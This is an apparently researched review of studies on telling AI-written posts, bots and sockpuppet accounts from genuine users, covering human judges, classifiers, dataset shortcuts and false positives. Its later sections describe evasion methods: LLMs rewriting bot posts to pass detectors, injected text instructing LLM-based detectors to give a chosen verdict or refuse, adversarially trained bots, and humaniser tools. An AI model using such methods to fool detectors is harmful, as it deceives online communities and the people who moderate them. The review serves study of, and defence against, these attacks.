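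Joos and colleagues summarise six earlier experiments by Jakesch and colleagues (2023), in which more than 4,600 people could not reliably tell AI-written self-descriptions from human ones in professional, hospitality and dating profiles. In *LLMs Among Us*, by Radivojevic, Clark and Brenner (2024), 36 people discussed politics with 30 bots built on GPT-4, Claude and Llama 2 on a private server running Mastodon, a social network similar to Twitter. The participants did not know how many bots there were, and they correctly identified other accounts as human or bot 42% of the time. Radivojevic, Chou and colleagues later showed threads from the experiment to 1,095 people who could only read them, and they were also correct 42% of the time.

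Random guessing would be right half the time. These scores may have arisen because bots wrote many of the posts and participants assumed by default that the writers were human, as the LinkedIn readers did. The human participants were also playing personas written in the same way as the bots' instructions, which may have made them sound less like themselves. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how ordinary forum members compare with bots, but it suggests that being able to reply to a bot is not enough to expose it.

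### Practised readers

The results so far come mostly from people with no particular experience of machine writing. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, found that experience can matter a lot. They hired people to read non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words, half written by journalists and half by an LLM working from the same headlines. Four readers who rarely used LLMs, or never used them for writing, were confident in their answers but did little better than guessing, flagging 57% of the machine-written articles and 52% of the human ones. Five readers who often used LLMs for writing flagged about 93% of the machine-written articles and 3% of the human ones.

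Those five went on to read 300 articles in total, including some that the researchers had paraphrased or instructed the model to make sound more human. Their majority vote was wrong about one article. They noticed words that LLMs overuse, formulaic structures, and vaguely optimistic endings. The inexperienced readers tended to treat any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of AI.

Jones and Bergen, by contrast, found that frequent chatbot use did not consistently make interrogators more accurate. But using a chatbot is different from editing its prose every day, and the Turing test lacked two conditions that helped Russell's readers. An article shows far more of a writer's habits than eight short messages do, and the models wrote in something close to their usual style instead of imitating a teenager who makes typos. Russell and colleagues make no claim about social media posts.

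The majority vote also hid large differences between the five readers. One caught only 17% of the articles by o1-Pro, a newer model, and none of the o1-Pro articles meant to seem more human. Another caught 90% of the articles in that second group but wrongly flagged 23% of the human articles in the same batch. The majority vote was still right about every article in that batch because the readers made different mistakes.

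Taking a majority vote reduces individual errors but makes shared misconceptions worse. If five people are each right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, the majority is right 99% of the time. If each is right 61% of the time, like the readers of the Reddit threads, the majority would be right only 70% of the time. If each is right 27% of the time, like the interrogators facing GPT-4.5 with its persona, the majority would be right just 13% of the time.

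### A community that looks for fakes

Members of the Reddit community r/RealOrAI judge together whether images and videos are real or AI-generated. Elmas (2026), in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now*, studied about a year of the community's activity. In some posts, the submitter already knows the answer and challenges the others to guess. A bot summarises the comments after 12 hours and then reveals the answer. Of the 285 such posts with both a group verdict and a known answer, the group judged about 72% correctly.

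The group erred in the opposite direction from the LinkedIn readers, calling 55 real items AI and missing only 24 AI items. Over the year, the odds that it would wrongly flag a real item rose by about 16% a month. It also seemed to get better at catching AI items, but Elmas found no significant change in overall accuracy. The simplest explanation is that members became more willing to say "AI" without getting better at telling the difference, which is much like lowering a detector's cut-off.

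Text has no visual clues such as distorted hands, and people who submit a challenge probably choose difficult items. But members could become similarly suspicious on any forum where they expect AI-made content, and this would do more damage where such content is rare. The table applies the error rates from three studies to a hypothetical forum where 1% of the content is AI-made.

| Judges and material | AI items flagged | Human items wrongly flagged | Precision if 1% is AI |
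|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn readers, rewritten posts | 43% | 22% | About 2% |
| r/RealOrAI as a group, images and video | 80% | 33% | About 2% |
| Inexperienced readers, articles | 57% | 52% | About 1% |
| Frequent LLM users individually, articles | 93% | 3% | About 20% |

The table omits the majority vote of Russell's five readers because it flagged none of the 150 human articles, which leaves its false-positive rate uncertain. If the true rate were 1%, the vote would still have about a one-in-five chance of making no errors in 150 tries, and only half of its flags on this forum would be correct. Each reader also costs $2 per article, so a five-person vote costs $10, which is affordable for a disputed account but not for every comment. Volunteer moderators get some of the same practice for free, but usually on much shorter texts.

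Tracing an item to its source, as some members of r/RealOrAI do, could be useful elsewhere. Only 4% of the comments that gave reasons did this, but this evidence was 4.3 times as common in the bot's summaries of the discussion. A group can benefit from one member who finds the original, even if everyone else judges by appearance. On a text forum, the equivalent would be finding the old comment that "oldgold88" has copied.

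### A computational Turing test

Machine writing may differ from human writing in ways that people don't notice. Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, replaced the human judge with a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort texts into groups. They had nine open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) write one-sentence replies in the style of particular users of X, Bluesky and Reddit's r/politics. They trained the classifier on equal numbers of real and generated replies and tested it on replies that were not used in training.

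When the models had only a description of the user to imitate, the classifier was right at least 85% of the time on every platform. Giving the models examples of the user's writing and relevant earlier posts made their replies harder to detect, and the classifier was right 75% to 85% of the time on the most human-like models in their best set-ups. Pagan and colleagues then imitated a careful operator by generating 20 replies to each message and using a second program to choose the one most likely to pass as human. This usually lowered accuracy by another 5 to 10 percentage points, but never to the 50% expected from guessing.

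Rudeness was among the most persistent clues, because real users write more toxic replies than LLMs do. Word length and emotional language also distinguished the models' replies from real ones. Extra examples largely corrected the models' use of hashtags and emojis on X, but not their emotional tone. The most accurate readers in Bouleimen and colleagues' study similarly said that the artificial threads lacked sarcasm and were too formal and polite. People can therefore notice some of the same clues as the classifier, but the classifier weighs them consistently across thousands of replies.

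By Garland's reasoning, an accuracy of 75% on an even mix implies a total variation distance of at least 0.5 between the real and generated replies, which is a lot for single sentences. Software is probably better than people at this task, but the 75% can't be compared directly with the Reddit readers' 61%, because the studies used different texts and models, and Pagan and colleagues did not show their replies to human judges. Their classifier also trained on labelled output from the same model and set-up it was tested on, an advantage no forum has. An accuracy of 75% would still be far too low for automatic bans. If 1% of replies were generated and the error rate were the same for both kinds of reply, only about 3% of the flagged replies would be generated.

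Most of the models Pagan and colleagues tested were small, and newer ones may imitate people better. But size alone did not make models harder to detect in this study, and models tuned to follow instructions were easier to detect than the raw versions. The study also found that the replies that best evaded detection were less similar in meaning to what the real user had written. That is a problem for a social scientist who wants to simulate the user, but less of one for a puppetmaster, who needs only a plausible reply that serves the campaign.

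### What the game leaves out

As in Turing's framing, whether a machine seems human depends on the judge as well as the machine. Slang is good evidence of a human author until sockpuppet operators tell a model to use it. After that, readers who rely on slang do worse than chance. A forum's advice on spotting AI writing will go out of date in the same way.

But the modern version of the game tests only whether a human is present. Dana, who praises mattresses for $20 a post, would pass without trying, and so would a hundred marketing agency employees working from the same script. Marta might fail, although she means everything she posts. Turing's original game, with a man and a woman, is closer to the sockpuppet problem because both players are human and the deception is about who they are. Even in that game, though, the players are two separate people. Someone could question both of Greg's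 accounts for an hour, establish that a human runs each one, and still not know that it is the same person.

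## How classifiers score on labelled data, and why the scores do not carry over

A record of what two accounts do might show that one person runs both, which a conversation can't. The accounts may go quiet at the same hours, join the same arguments and misspell the same words. Researchers now usually train classifiers on labelled examples rather than write rules for such clues by hand.

### Training a detector

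The researcher first turns each labelled account into a list of numbers, called *features*, such as its age in days, the average length of its posts and the share of its posts that are replies. A learning program then searches for a way to combine these features that reproduces the labels, and the resulting combination is called the *model*.

One of the simplest models is a decision tree, a series of yes/no questions. The program tries many questions, such as whether an account is less than 30 days old, and keeps the one that best separates fake accounts from genuine ones. It then repeats the search within each of the two groups. A random forest combines many trees, each trained on a different random portion of the data. A neural network adjusts many numerical weights and can work directly from the text of posts. More flexible models pick up subtler patterns, but it is harder to see which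 patterns they use.

A flexible model can also memorise its examples. Researchers therefore hold some accounts back during training and score the model on those, to test whether what it learned applies to accounts it hasn't seen. But the held-out accounts normally come from the same collection as the rest. If a researcher found all the bots in one place and all the humans in another, the held-out accounts are split the same way, and the model gets a high score for telling the two sources apart.

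### One account or a pair

Kumar and colleagues labelled accounts as sockpuppets if they had posted together from one IP address at least three times. They chose three because the accounts paired at that threshold posted closest together in time and wrote posts of the most similar length. They excluded the 5% of accounts in each community that had used the most IP addresses, since these were likely to share one with another user by chance.

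The sockpuppets averaged 699 posts each, compared with 19 for other users. Part of that gap comes from the rule, which can't identify anyone with fewer than three posts. For a fairer comparison, the researchers matched each sockpuppet with an ordinary user who posted about as often in the same discussions. The remaining differences were mostly small. Replies made up 65% of the sockpuppets' posts and 51% of the ordinary users' posts. Moderators deleted 11% of the sockpuppets' posts and 8% of the ordinary users'. Sockpuppets wrote slightly shorter sentences (12.4 words against 12.9) and used "I" slightly more.

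Pairs of accounts with one owner stood out much more. On average they posted together in 6.57 comment threads, compared with 0.33 for random pairs of ordinary users, and voted on each other's posts 9.35 times, compared with 0.40. But judging by words of agreement and disagreement, only 30% of sockpuppets supported their partner, as Greg's does, while 60% were neutral and 10% argued against it. Kumar and colleagues suggest that some of the opposing accounts were meant to attract attention or to make the other side look foolish.

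The researchers then trained random forests for two tasks. The first was to judge whether a single account was a sockpuppet. The second was to pick which of two accounts had the same owner as a known sockpuppet.

| Features | AUROC, single account | AUROC, finding the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Activity, such as timing and replies | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Community response, such as downvotes and deletions | 0.54 | 0.56 |
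| Text of posts | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| All features | 0.68 | 0.91 |

(The paper's introduction gives the last figure as 0.90.)

Finding a known sockpuppet's partner is easier than identifying a sockpuppet on its own, because individual users differ from one another far more than the average sockpuppet differs from the average user. Many ordinary people write short sentences and often say "I", so these habits are weak evidence that an account is a sockpuppet. When the model has a known sockpuppet to compare with, it can look for another account with the same habits, whether or not they are typical of sockpuppets. It can also use evidence about the pair, such as how often the two accounts take part in the same thread.

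The 0.86 for activity is probably inflated, because joint posting helped to define the labels. The 0.80 for text is more trustworthy, because the labelling used nothing from the text except post length, which helped to set the threshold. Much of the advantage is therefore probably real.

The test was still easier than the task on a forum because it offered only two candidates. With an AUROC of 0.91, if a moderator searched 10,000 similar accounts for the partner, about 900 of them would on average score higher than the right one. A model like this could help rank a handful of accounts that already look connected, but it could not search a whole community alone.

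### Sockpuppets on Wikipedia

Researchers have proposed many detectors for Wikipedia, but tested them on different data, so their scores were not comparable. Mielinytė (2023), in *Detecting Sockpuppet Accounts in Wikipedia*, suggests this may be one reason why Wikipedia had adopted none of them. An early example from 2013, by Solorio and colleagues, used 239 features of writing style and trained a separate model for each of 77 investigations. It was right 69% of the time. When the team expanded the data to 632 cases, the model's F1 score rose only from 72% to 73%. (F1 is an average of precision and recall that is high only when both are high.)

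Mielinytė rebuilt detectors based on text, on other behaviour and on both, and tested them on the same talk-page comments from 4,966 accounts, half of them sockpuppets. A newer model, RoBERTa, a neural network pretrained on a large amount of general text, did best, with a recall of 84.4% and a false-positive rate of 9.8%. It did about as well on topics and time periods absent from its training data, though all the data came from one site. Mielinytė concludes that the false-positive rate is too high for the model to do more than help human investigators. If 1% of accounts were sockpuppets, only about 8% of its flags would be correct.

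These results look far better than the 0.57 that Kumar and colleagues got from text when judging single accounts. But Kumar's team matched every sockpuppet with an ordinary user from the same discussions, which removes easy clues such as subject matter. A detector's score depends both on how good the model is and on which genuine accounts it has to distinguish from the fakes.

### Accidents of collection

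The clearest evidence of this comes from Twitter, the subject of most research on bots. *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets* (Hays, Schutzman and colleagues, 2023) examined 11 sets of labelled accounts that researchers commonly use to compare detectors. A neural network had achieved an essentially perfect score on one of the most popular sets. On the same set, Hays and colleagues reached 98% accuracy by checking only whether an account had ever tweeted the word "earthquake".

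The genuine accounts came from an earlier project on natural disasters. An automated account had replied to people who tweeted about earthquakes to ask about their situation, and those who answered sensibly went into the dataset as humans. The labels were probably right, but a model can score almost perfectly on this dataset by recognising people who tweet about earthquakes, which would be useless for finding bots anywhere else.

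Other datasets had similar shortcuts. In one from 2020, a classifier that checked only whether Twitter had verified an account was 82% accurate, five percentage points below the best published model. The dataset's creators had started from well-known verified users and automatically labelled every verified account human. In another dataset, the date an account opened was a strong clue to its label, probably because the researchers had spent eight months catching active spammers, whose accounts seldom last long.

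To test whether bots really are as easy to recognise as simple rules suggest, Hays and colleagues trained random forests on all but one dataset and tested them on the one left out. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of bots caught and the share of humans correctly cleared, so guessing gives 50%. The models scored between 52% and 62% on seven of the ten datasets tested this way. They scored between 77% and 84% on the other three, but those shared accounts or collection methods with the training data. The models used only four features, such as the number of followers, so a detector with more features might do somewhat better. However, adding features did not change the overall pattern in a related test that trained on one dataset and tested on another.

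Similar problems appear on Reddit. In *Karma Chameleons*, Floam (2025) obtained a list of 4,844 suspected bots from volunteers who hunt them, and trained decision trees to distinguish samples of these accounts from different groups of presumed humans. In the table, "karma" means Reddit's running total of upvotes minus downvotes.

| Presumed humans | Accuracy | Most useful features |
|---|---|---|
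| Reddit staff and public figures | 85% | Comment karma |
| Members of communities about places | 88% | Post karma and comment karma |
| Members of university communities | 80% | Account creation date and ratio of posts to comments |

The public figures came from r/IAmA, where celebrities and others earn a lot of comment karma by answering questions in the comments, and the tree learned to recognise that pattern. Some of the variation between rows is chance, because the test sets had only 34 to 88 accounts, but the choice of human accounts is an obvious cause of the r/IAmA result.

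### Fakes made for research

Researchers can be sure of their labels if they produce the fakes themselves, but such fakes may not resemble the ones in circulation. Some researchers paid people to write fake hotel reviews, and classifiers could tell these from real reviews by their wording with nearly 90% accuracy. Mukherjee and colleagues later tried the same approach on reviews that the site Yelp had filtered out as suspicious, and accuracy was only about 68% (*What Yelp Fake Review Filter Might Be Doing?*, 2013).

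Someone who fakes reviews for a living has more practice, and more reason to make them convincing, than a person who invents one for a researcher. But the 68% is an imperfect measure of how hard real fakes are to catch, because Yelp's filter makes mistakes. A classifier that identified every fake correctly would still sometimes disagree with it.

LLMs have made it possible to produce fake comments by the million. In *XDAC* (2025), Go, Kim and colleagues presented a detector for Korean news comments, which average 11 words. The researchers collected 1.3 million comments from 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and had 14 LLMs generate another million, with instructions to use informal language, emojis and natural emotion. Four people judged 67% of a sample of generated comments to be human-written, and 73% of the real ones. The detector had an F1 score of 98.5%. It caught 99.3% of the generated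 comments and wrongly flagged 2.6% of the human ones.

Much of the advantage of Go and colleagues' detector came from details that readers tend to overlook. About 26% of the human comments contained double spaces, line breaks or similar formatting, compared with 1% of the generated ones. Half the human comments repeated a character, as in the Korean equivalent of "hahaha", compared with 12% of the generated ones. They designed the detector to register repetition, spacing and typical phrases. Without these additions, its F1 score was 95.3%.

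The judges also rated 78% of the human comments as negative, but only 38% of the generated ones. Comments in a real campaign might well be angrier than those in the test data. Go and colleagues acknowledge that real operators may use more advanced techniques and have people improve the output.

They then ran the detector on 5.2 million comments posted on Naver, South Korea's leading news platform, between January 2023 and August 2024. It flagged 108,132, or 2.1%. At the false-positive rate from the laboratory test, it would have flagged about 135,000 even if humans had written every comment. The total therefore provides no evidence that any of the comments came from an LLM.

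Go and colleagues narrowed the list to the 27,029 comments with the highest scores and found that these had the same linguistic patterns as known LLM comments. But the detector had selected them for those patterns, so this isn't independent confirmation. They also found accounts with many flagged comments, which is better evidence, though a person with an unusual style would get repeated flags too.

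### When the bots change

Even a representative dataset goes out of date. Botometer, the best-known public detector for Twitter, began as BotOrNot and received hundreds of thousands of queries a day by the early 2020s. Social scientists used detectors like it to separate bots from people before studying subjects such as elections and vaccines, so detection errors could affect their conclusions.

Botometer's developers tried to keep up with new bots by adding datasets. A later version used a separate specialised classifier for each type of bot, such as spammers or fake followers. Hays and colleagues doubt that this solves the problem. They found that they could use simple rules to identify which dataset a bot came from, even among bots of the same type, which suggests that each dataset covers only a narrow group. A classifier trained on these datasets could still miss spammers unlike those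 it was trained on.

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020) found in *The False Positive Problem of Automatic Bot Detection in Social Science Research* that Botometer's results for an account could change as the account's activity changed, so the month in which a researcher ran the tool could affect who counted as a bot. Hays and colleagues also cite work by Gallwitz and Kreil, who checked accounts by hand and found people wrongly labelled as bots in popular datasets. Other studies they cite found that human labellers are more likely to call an account a bot if they disagree with its opinions. A model trained on such labels can learn the same bias, and its biased answers will count as correct on a held-out test with the same labels.

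Newer detectors target bots that write with LLMs. *TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) combines three kinds of evidence: the account's profile; the order of its original posts, retweets and replies; and scores from two detectors of machine-written text. The program writes the order of posts as a string of letters and compresses it, since repetitive sequences shrink more. An older method that relied on compressing such sequences was right 82% of the time on one dataset of LLM bots and 53% on another. TRACE-Bot was right 98.5% and 97.5% of the time on the same datasets.

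On the first dataset, Fox8-23, the system's published scores correspond to catching 225 of 228 bots and wrongly flagging 4 of 228 genuine accounts. But when Wang and colleagues removed parts of the system, the profile alone was enough for detection.

| Evidence used | Accuracy on Fox8-23 | Accuracy on BotSim-24 |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 98.5% | 97.5% |
| Profile only | 98.5% | 99.0% |
| Sequence of actions only | 88.2% | 55.0% |
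| Machine-text scores only | 82.2% | 79.5% |

Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that profiles are highly informative, but the result may instead reflect how the datasets were assembled. The genuine accounts in Fox8-23 come from four older collections, at least three of which predate ChatGPT by several years and are among those that Hays and colleagues examined. The profile data include each account's creation date, so the model may partly be separating old accounts from new ones. The bots in BotSim-24 come from a simulation, and the model may be detecting how the simulation fills in a profile. Training TRACE-Bot on one dataset and testing it on the other would better indicate how it would perform on new bots.

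Collecting new examples is difficult because bots disappear. When Floam gathered profile data in February 2025, only 3,048 of the 4,844 suspected bots were still active. Two months later, fewer than 1,800 were, and Reddit had shadowbanned most of the others. A detector that needs profile data can therefore train only on bots that stayed active until someone collected their data.

### Detectors that need no labels

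Some detectors of machine-written text avoid the problem of unrepresentative training sets by not training on labelled examples. Fast-DetectGPT, one of the two text detectors in TRACE-Bot, runs a text through a language model and compares the probability the model assigns to each word with the probabilities of the words it would typically generate at that point. LLM text tends to score higher than human text. The method can't pick up quirks of a labelled training set, such as genuine users mentioning earthquakes, but it needs enough words to measure.

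In *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) tested detectors of LLM-written text on Reddit posts and comments. They took 300 posts from before ChatGPT and had four LLMs write new posts from the same titles, as well as comments replying to the posts. On posts, Fast-DetectGPT had an AUROC between 0.875 and 0.966, depending on the LLM. On comments, it reached 0.794 for GPT-4o but only 0.552 to 0.664 for the other three, so they could rely on it for just one model. Binoculars, a second detector that compares the text's probabilities under two language models, did better on comments.

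| LLM that wrote the comments | AUROC of Binoculars |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.939 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.850 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.768 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.698 |

GLM-5.2, a 2026 model, was the hardest to detect. The researchers excluded comments under 200 characters as too short to score reliably, so none of these scores cover them. That removed more than half the comments in communities where people ask for practical information, and almost three-quarters of those in hobby communities.

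Ibrahim and Zaki used these imperfect detectors without labelling any post as AI or human. They compared average scores in information and hobby communities before and after ChatGPT's release. If a detector overrates some group's writing by a constant amount, the error cancels out. By this measure, the share of AI-written posts rose two to three percentage points more in the information communities than in the hobby ones, while comments showed no extra rise. The result for comments is weaker because neither detector could reliably recognise comments by two of the four LLMs. Still, a forum could use this approach to follow a trend, even with a detector far too inaccurate to justify banning anyone.

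### Which genuine writers get flagged

An overall false-positive rate can hide differences between groups of people. Some autistic writers have reported that others mistake their work for AI output. In *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, Chambers and Kelley (2025) ran a detector on about 60,000 Reddit posts, one per author, from 13 communities for autistic people and 12 general communities where people tell similar kinds of personal stories. The detector flagged 1.9% of the posts from the autism communities and 1.5% of the others.

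The gap remained after Chambers and Kelley controlled for post length, word and sentence length, how predictable the wording was, and whether the post was posted before or after the start of 2020. With these controls, posts from the autism communities had about 25% higher odds of being flagged. Shorter posts were more likely to be flagged, so the researchers repeated the test on 33,216 posts, all cut to 300 words. In that test, the classifier flagged 1.7% of posts from the autism communities and 1.2% of the others, and the odds were 50% higher for the autism communities.

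These controls don't settle whether autism is the cause. Community membership is only a rough sign of who is autistic, and the researchers did not closely match the topics of the posts. An LLM may have written some of the later posts, and if one group used LLMs more than the other, controlling for the date would not remove the difference. It is also unclear which features of the posts triggered the detector. Predictable wording is the usual explanation for false positives, but the posts from the autism communities were, if anything, slightly less predictable.

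The detector also dates from 2019, when OpenAI released it to recognise text from GPT-2, so the gap may be larger or smaller for current detectors. In the test with equal lengths, it flagged posts from 2020 onwards less often than earlier ones, possibly because it misses text from newer LLMs. A forum that used it today could let most machine-written posts through and still flag some genuine members.

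A difference of four flags per thousand posts matters because active members post repeatedly. If every post had an independent 1.5% chance of being flagged, 78% of members with 100 posts would have at least one flag. At 1.9%, 85% would. In practice, flags probably cluster on people whose style resembles a machine's, which would leave more members with none and a few with many.

Chambers and Kelley also cite a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues, which found that several detectors were more likely to flag text by non-native English speakers. Turnitin, which sells detection software to schools and universities, responded that its detector showed a significant difference only in texts under 300 words. Almost all forum comments are shorter than that.

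## Experiments that pit AI evasion against AI detection

Few of the fakes in those benchmarks were made by people who knew the detector and were trying to evade it. On a live forum, puppetmasters notice what gets their accounts removed and stop doing it. Researchers have tested the effect of such evasion by building a detector, using an LLM to disguise the fakes, and measuring how much worse the detector does.

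### Why fixed rules stop working

Suppose a forum hides links posted by accounts less than 30 days old. The rule stops spammers only until they work it out and start opening accounts a month early, but it keeps inconveniencing genuine newcomers, who have no reason to plan around it. Spammers can get around other rules too, since software can vary its posting hours and an LLM can reword any phrase that a filter blocks.

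*What Does the Bot Say?* (Feng, Wan and colleagues, 2024) describes several rounds of detection and evasion on Twitter. Early detectors relied on profile data, so bot operators altered their bots' profiles. Later detectors analysed text, so operators mixed their own messages with reposts of genuine content. When detectors began to use data on who follows whom, advanced bots followed and unfollowed accounts strategically.

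Some signals are harder to fake than others. Orenstein and Birman (2026), in *Breaking and Defending LLM-Powered Social Media Bot Detection Systems*, note that profile data are fairly static and that connections to other users take effort to build, whereas anyone can rewrite text. A rule can therefore remain useful after puppetmasters learn it if complying is much harder for them than for an ordinary member. A 30-day wait is a weak rule because a puppetmaster can wait with fifty accounts at once.

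### LLMs on both sides

Feng and colleagues tested LLMs first to detect bots and then to help bots evade detection. For detection, they trained versions of ChatGPT on 1,000 labelled Twitter accounts to classify accounts by their profiles, posts and follower networks, then combined the results by majority vote. This raised the best F1 score from 0.891 to 0.915 on the TwiBot-20 dataset, and from 0.726 to 0.792, or 9.1%, on the larger TwiBot-22.

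They then had LLMs rewrite the bots' posts and suggest which accounts the bots should follow or unfollow. The F1 score of the worst-affected detector, an older one that relied on the follower network, fell from 0.766 to 0.539. That drop came from changing whom the bots followed, so it may not carry over to forums, where follower networks usually matter less. The most effective text change was to rewrite a post repeatedly using a classifier's scores as feedback. The LLM detector lost only 2.3 percentage points of accuracy on average.

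Orenstein and Birman attacked detectors that are themselves LLMs. They took 2,000 accounts from TwiBot-20, half of them bots, and gave each account's profile and posts to three small open models: Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B. They prompted each model to classify the account as a bot or a human and explain why. Mistral classified nearly every account as human and caught only 4.5% of the bots, so its results are of little use for measuring evasion. The other two were about 90% accurate before any attack.

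One kind of attack rewrote the bots' posts to sound more legitimate. The simplest version asked an LLM to do this, while others also gave it examples of genuine posts, feedback from a classifier, or advice on which topics and moods looked suspicious. The second kind of attack left the posts alone and added text aimed at the detecting model. Some of this text instructed the model to give a particular answer, some triggered a refusal, and some caused endless output. The second kind is possible because an LLM receives its instructions and the posts as one stream of text and can't reliably separate them, a weakness that older classifiers that count features don't have.

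| Attack | Gemma's accuracy | Llama's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 91% |
| Rewritten posts, average of four methods | 60% | 85% |
| Text aimed at the detector, average of three methods | 47% | 49% |

Guessing would score 50%. The paper's headline figure, a reduction of up to 48%, is Gemma's drop from 89% to 47% as a share of the original 89%. In the worst case, rewriting alone was almost as damaging, cutting Gemma's score to 50%. If the model still wrongly flagged 8% of genuine accounts, as it did before the attack, it caught only about 8% of the bots.

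Text aimed at the detector did more damage but is also easier to spot. Ordinary members have little reason to address a bot detector, so a human reader would probably notice a post that did. If the model fails to give a verdict on an account, the forum could also send that account to a moderator instead of letting it through.

Some defences backfired. Warning the models that posts might contain manipulation cut Llama's average accuracy against these attacks from 49% to 39%, and Gemma's from 47% to 25%. A better defence for Llama was to include a question with a known answer, to check that the model was still following its original instructions. This raised its average accuracy to 86%, but its accuracy against text that argued for a particular verdict rose only to 63%.

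No single defence worked everywhere, so Orenstein and Birman combined several. In their system, a group of models with different instructions votes on whether somebody has tampered with an account's text. Suspicious accounts then go through a second stage with extra safeguards before the final verdict. Under attack, the system was 86% accurate, with a recall of 85.5% and a false-positive rate of 13.0%, while Llama and Gemma averaged 73% without it.

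On a forum with 1,000,000 accounts, 1% of them bots, a detector with those error rates would flag 8,550 bots and about 129,000 genuine accounts, a precision of about 6%. Precision would be almost as low without the attacks. Before any attack, Llama and Gemma had an average recall of 93% and a false-positive rate of 13%, which would give a precision of about 7%. Even if no puppetmaster ever adapted, a forum would need far fewer false positives before it could ban anyone based on these verdicts.

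The study's accounts date from 2020 or earlier, before bots could use ChatGPT, and the researchers tested their defences against only the simplest kind of rewriting. They also chose the system's components based on how well they did earlier in the same experiments, which tends to inflate the final score. They left larger models and other platforms, including Reddit, to future work. A stronger model might be harder to manipulate as a detector, but it would also write better disguises, and this experiment can't show which effect would be larger.

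In a repeat test about six months later, Gemma's accuracy without any attack had dropped from 89% to 79% and Llama's from 91% to 85%. Orenstein and Birman suspect that updates to the models caused the drop. Whatever the cause, a forum would have to keep retesting an LLM detector after installing it, because its accuracy can change this much even when no one is trying to evade it.

### Training a bot and its detector together

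In those experiments the detector stayed the same while the attacker adapted. Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Social Bot via an Adversarial Learning Framework*, let both sides learn. They wanted to simulate public opinion with realistic artificial users and used bot detection to make those users more humanlike.

EvoBot is a version of Llama 2 7B that was first trained on real users' tweets. In each of four later rounds, it wrote several sets of tweets for a bot account, and the detector estimated how human the account looked with each set. Training then pushed EvoBot towards the set with the best score and away from the one with the worst. The detector also trained on EvoBot's latest tweets. Besides tweets, the detector used profile data and the follower network, which EvoBot could not change.

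EvoBot improved more than the detector. Averaged over all versions of the detector, the F1 score fell from 0.770 against the first version of EvoBot to 0.452 against the last. When Kong and colleagues matched each bot with the detector from the same round, the score fell from 0.851 to 0.550, with almost no change in the last round. In the idealised theory of such contests, the detector ends up doing no better than chance, but four rounds were not enough to test that here.

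EvoBot's tweets remained distinguishable from human ones. Their average length fell from 252 characters to 176, but real users' tweets averaged 94. EvoBot also evaded detection only slightly better than the bots already on Twitter. The original detector had an F1 score of 0.393 against the finished EvoBot, compared with 0.424 against the real bots in the dataset. Much of EvoBot's improvement over the four rounds may therefore have been from a poor imitation to one about as good as existing bots.

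Training against EvoBot raised the detector's F1 score on those real bots from 0.424 to 0.561. Scores also rose on two datasets that the detector had not trained on, but they stayed low. The F1 score rose from 0.237 to 0.343 on TwiBot-20, with an accuracy of only 53%, and from 0.148 to 0.285 on an older dataset, Cresci-15. Defenders can improve a detector by generating their own bots, but it may still be poor at detecting bots made by other people.

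### Disguising machine-written text

A puppetmaster who writes with an LLM may also have to get past a detector of machine-written text. In 2023, Krishna and colleagues built a model that paraphrased LLM text, preserving its meaning while largely evading the detectors of the time. In 2024, Nicks and colleagues trained an LLM on pairs of its own texts, one that a detector had flagged and one that it had missed, so that the LLM learned to prefer the kind the detector missed. In *DAMAGE* (2025), Masrour, Emi and Spero describe both studies and credit the first with starting a boom in *humanisers*, commercial tools that rewrite LLM text so that detectors classify it as human writing.

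Rewriting AI text to evade detection can make it easier to detect. In *Detecting the Machine* (2026), this happened when a small model lightly paraphrased ChatGPT's answers, apparently because the second model added patterns of its own. After heavier rewriting, every detector still had an AUROC of at least 0.857 on one of the two datasets, but the detectors flagged fewer texts at their usual cut-off because the scores had drifted towards the middle. A forum could lower its cut-off to catch these texts, but it would also get more false alarms.

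Paraphrasing is more effective at evading detection when a detector guides it. Cheng and colleagues' *Adversarial Paraphrasing* (2025) used a trained detector's scores to steer each rewrite towards human-looking text, and tested the results on eight detectors. One of these, RADAR, had been trained against a paraphraser to resist this kind of attack.

Commercial detectors are harder to fool than most of the free ones that researchers use, but recent tests of them disagree sharply. The table covers three tests of the detectors GPTZero, Pangram and Originality.ai. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) used reviews, blogs, news, novels and résumés. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) used abstracts of research papers. Epoch AI, a research group, used blogs, fiction and scientific writing, with the detector versions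 available in June 2026.

| Test | Disguise | GPTZero missed | Pangram missed | Originality.ai missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas | StealthGPT, a humaniser | About half or more in most genres | Few | Up to 21% |
| Karr and colleagues | Undetectable AI, a humaniser | 96% | 97% to 99% | – |
| Epoch AI | Imitating a particular author | 11% | 10% | 18% |

Epoch AI found that the same detectors missed at most 1% of undisguised passages that an LLM had written from scratch in response to a plain request. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the 495 human passages, all from before ChatGPT, but that result is still compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 0.6%. If Pangram wrongly flagged 0.6% of human posts and caught 90% of LLM posts, as it did with imitations, about 60% of its flags would be correct on a forum where 1% of posts came from an LLM.

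But Epoch AI's passages were about 500 words long. Jabarian and Imas also tested texts under 50 words, without a humaniser. On product reviews of that length, Pangram missed fewer than 1% of the LLM texts and wrongly flagged 1.9% of the human ones, though the sample was small. At those rates, if LLMs wrote 1% of posts, only about a third of Pangram's flags would be correct. GPTZero missed between 1% and 13% of the same reviews, depending on the LLM, and Originality.ai returned no score for some short texts. Cost is less of an obstacle, since checking a million comments at Pangram's average price of $0.0016 per short passage would cost $1,600.

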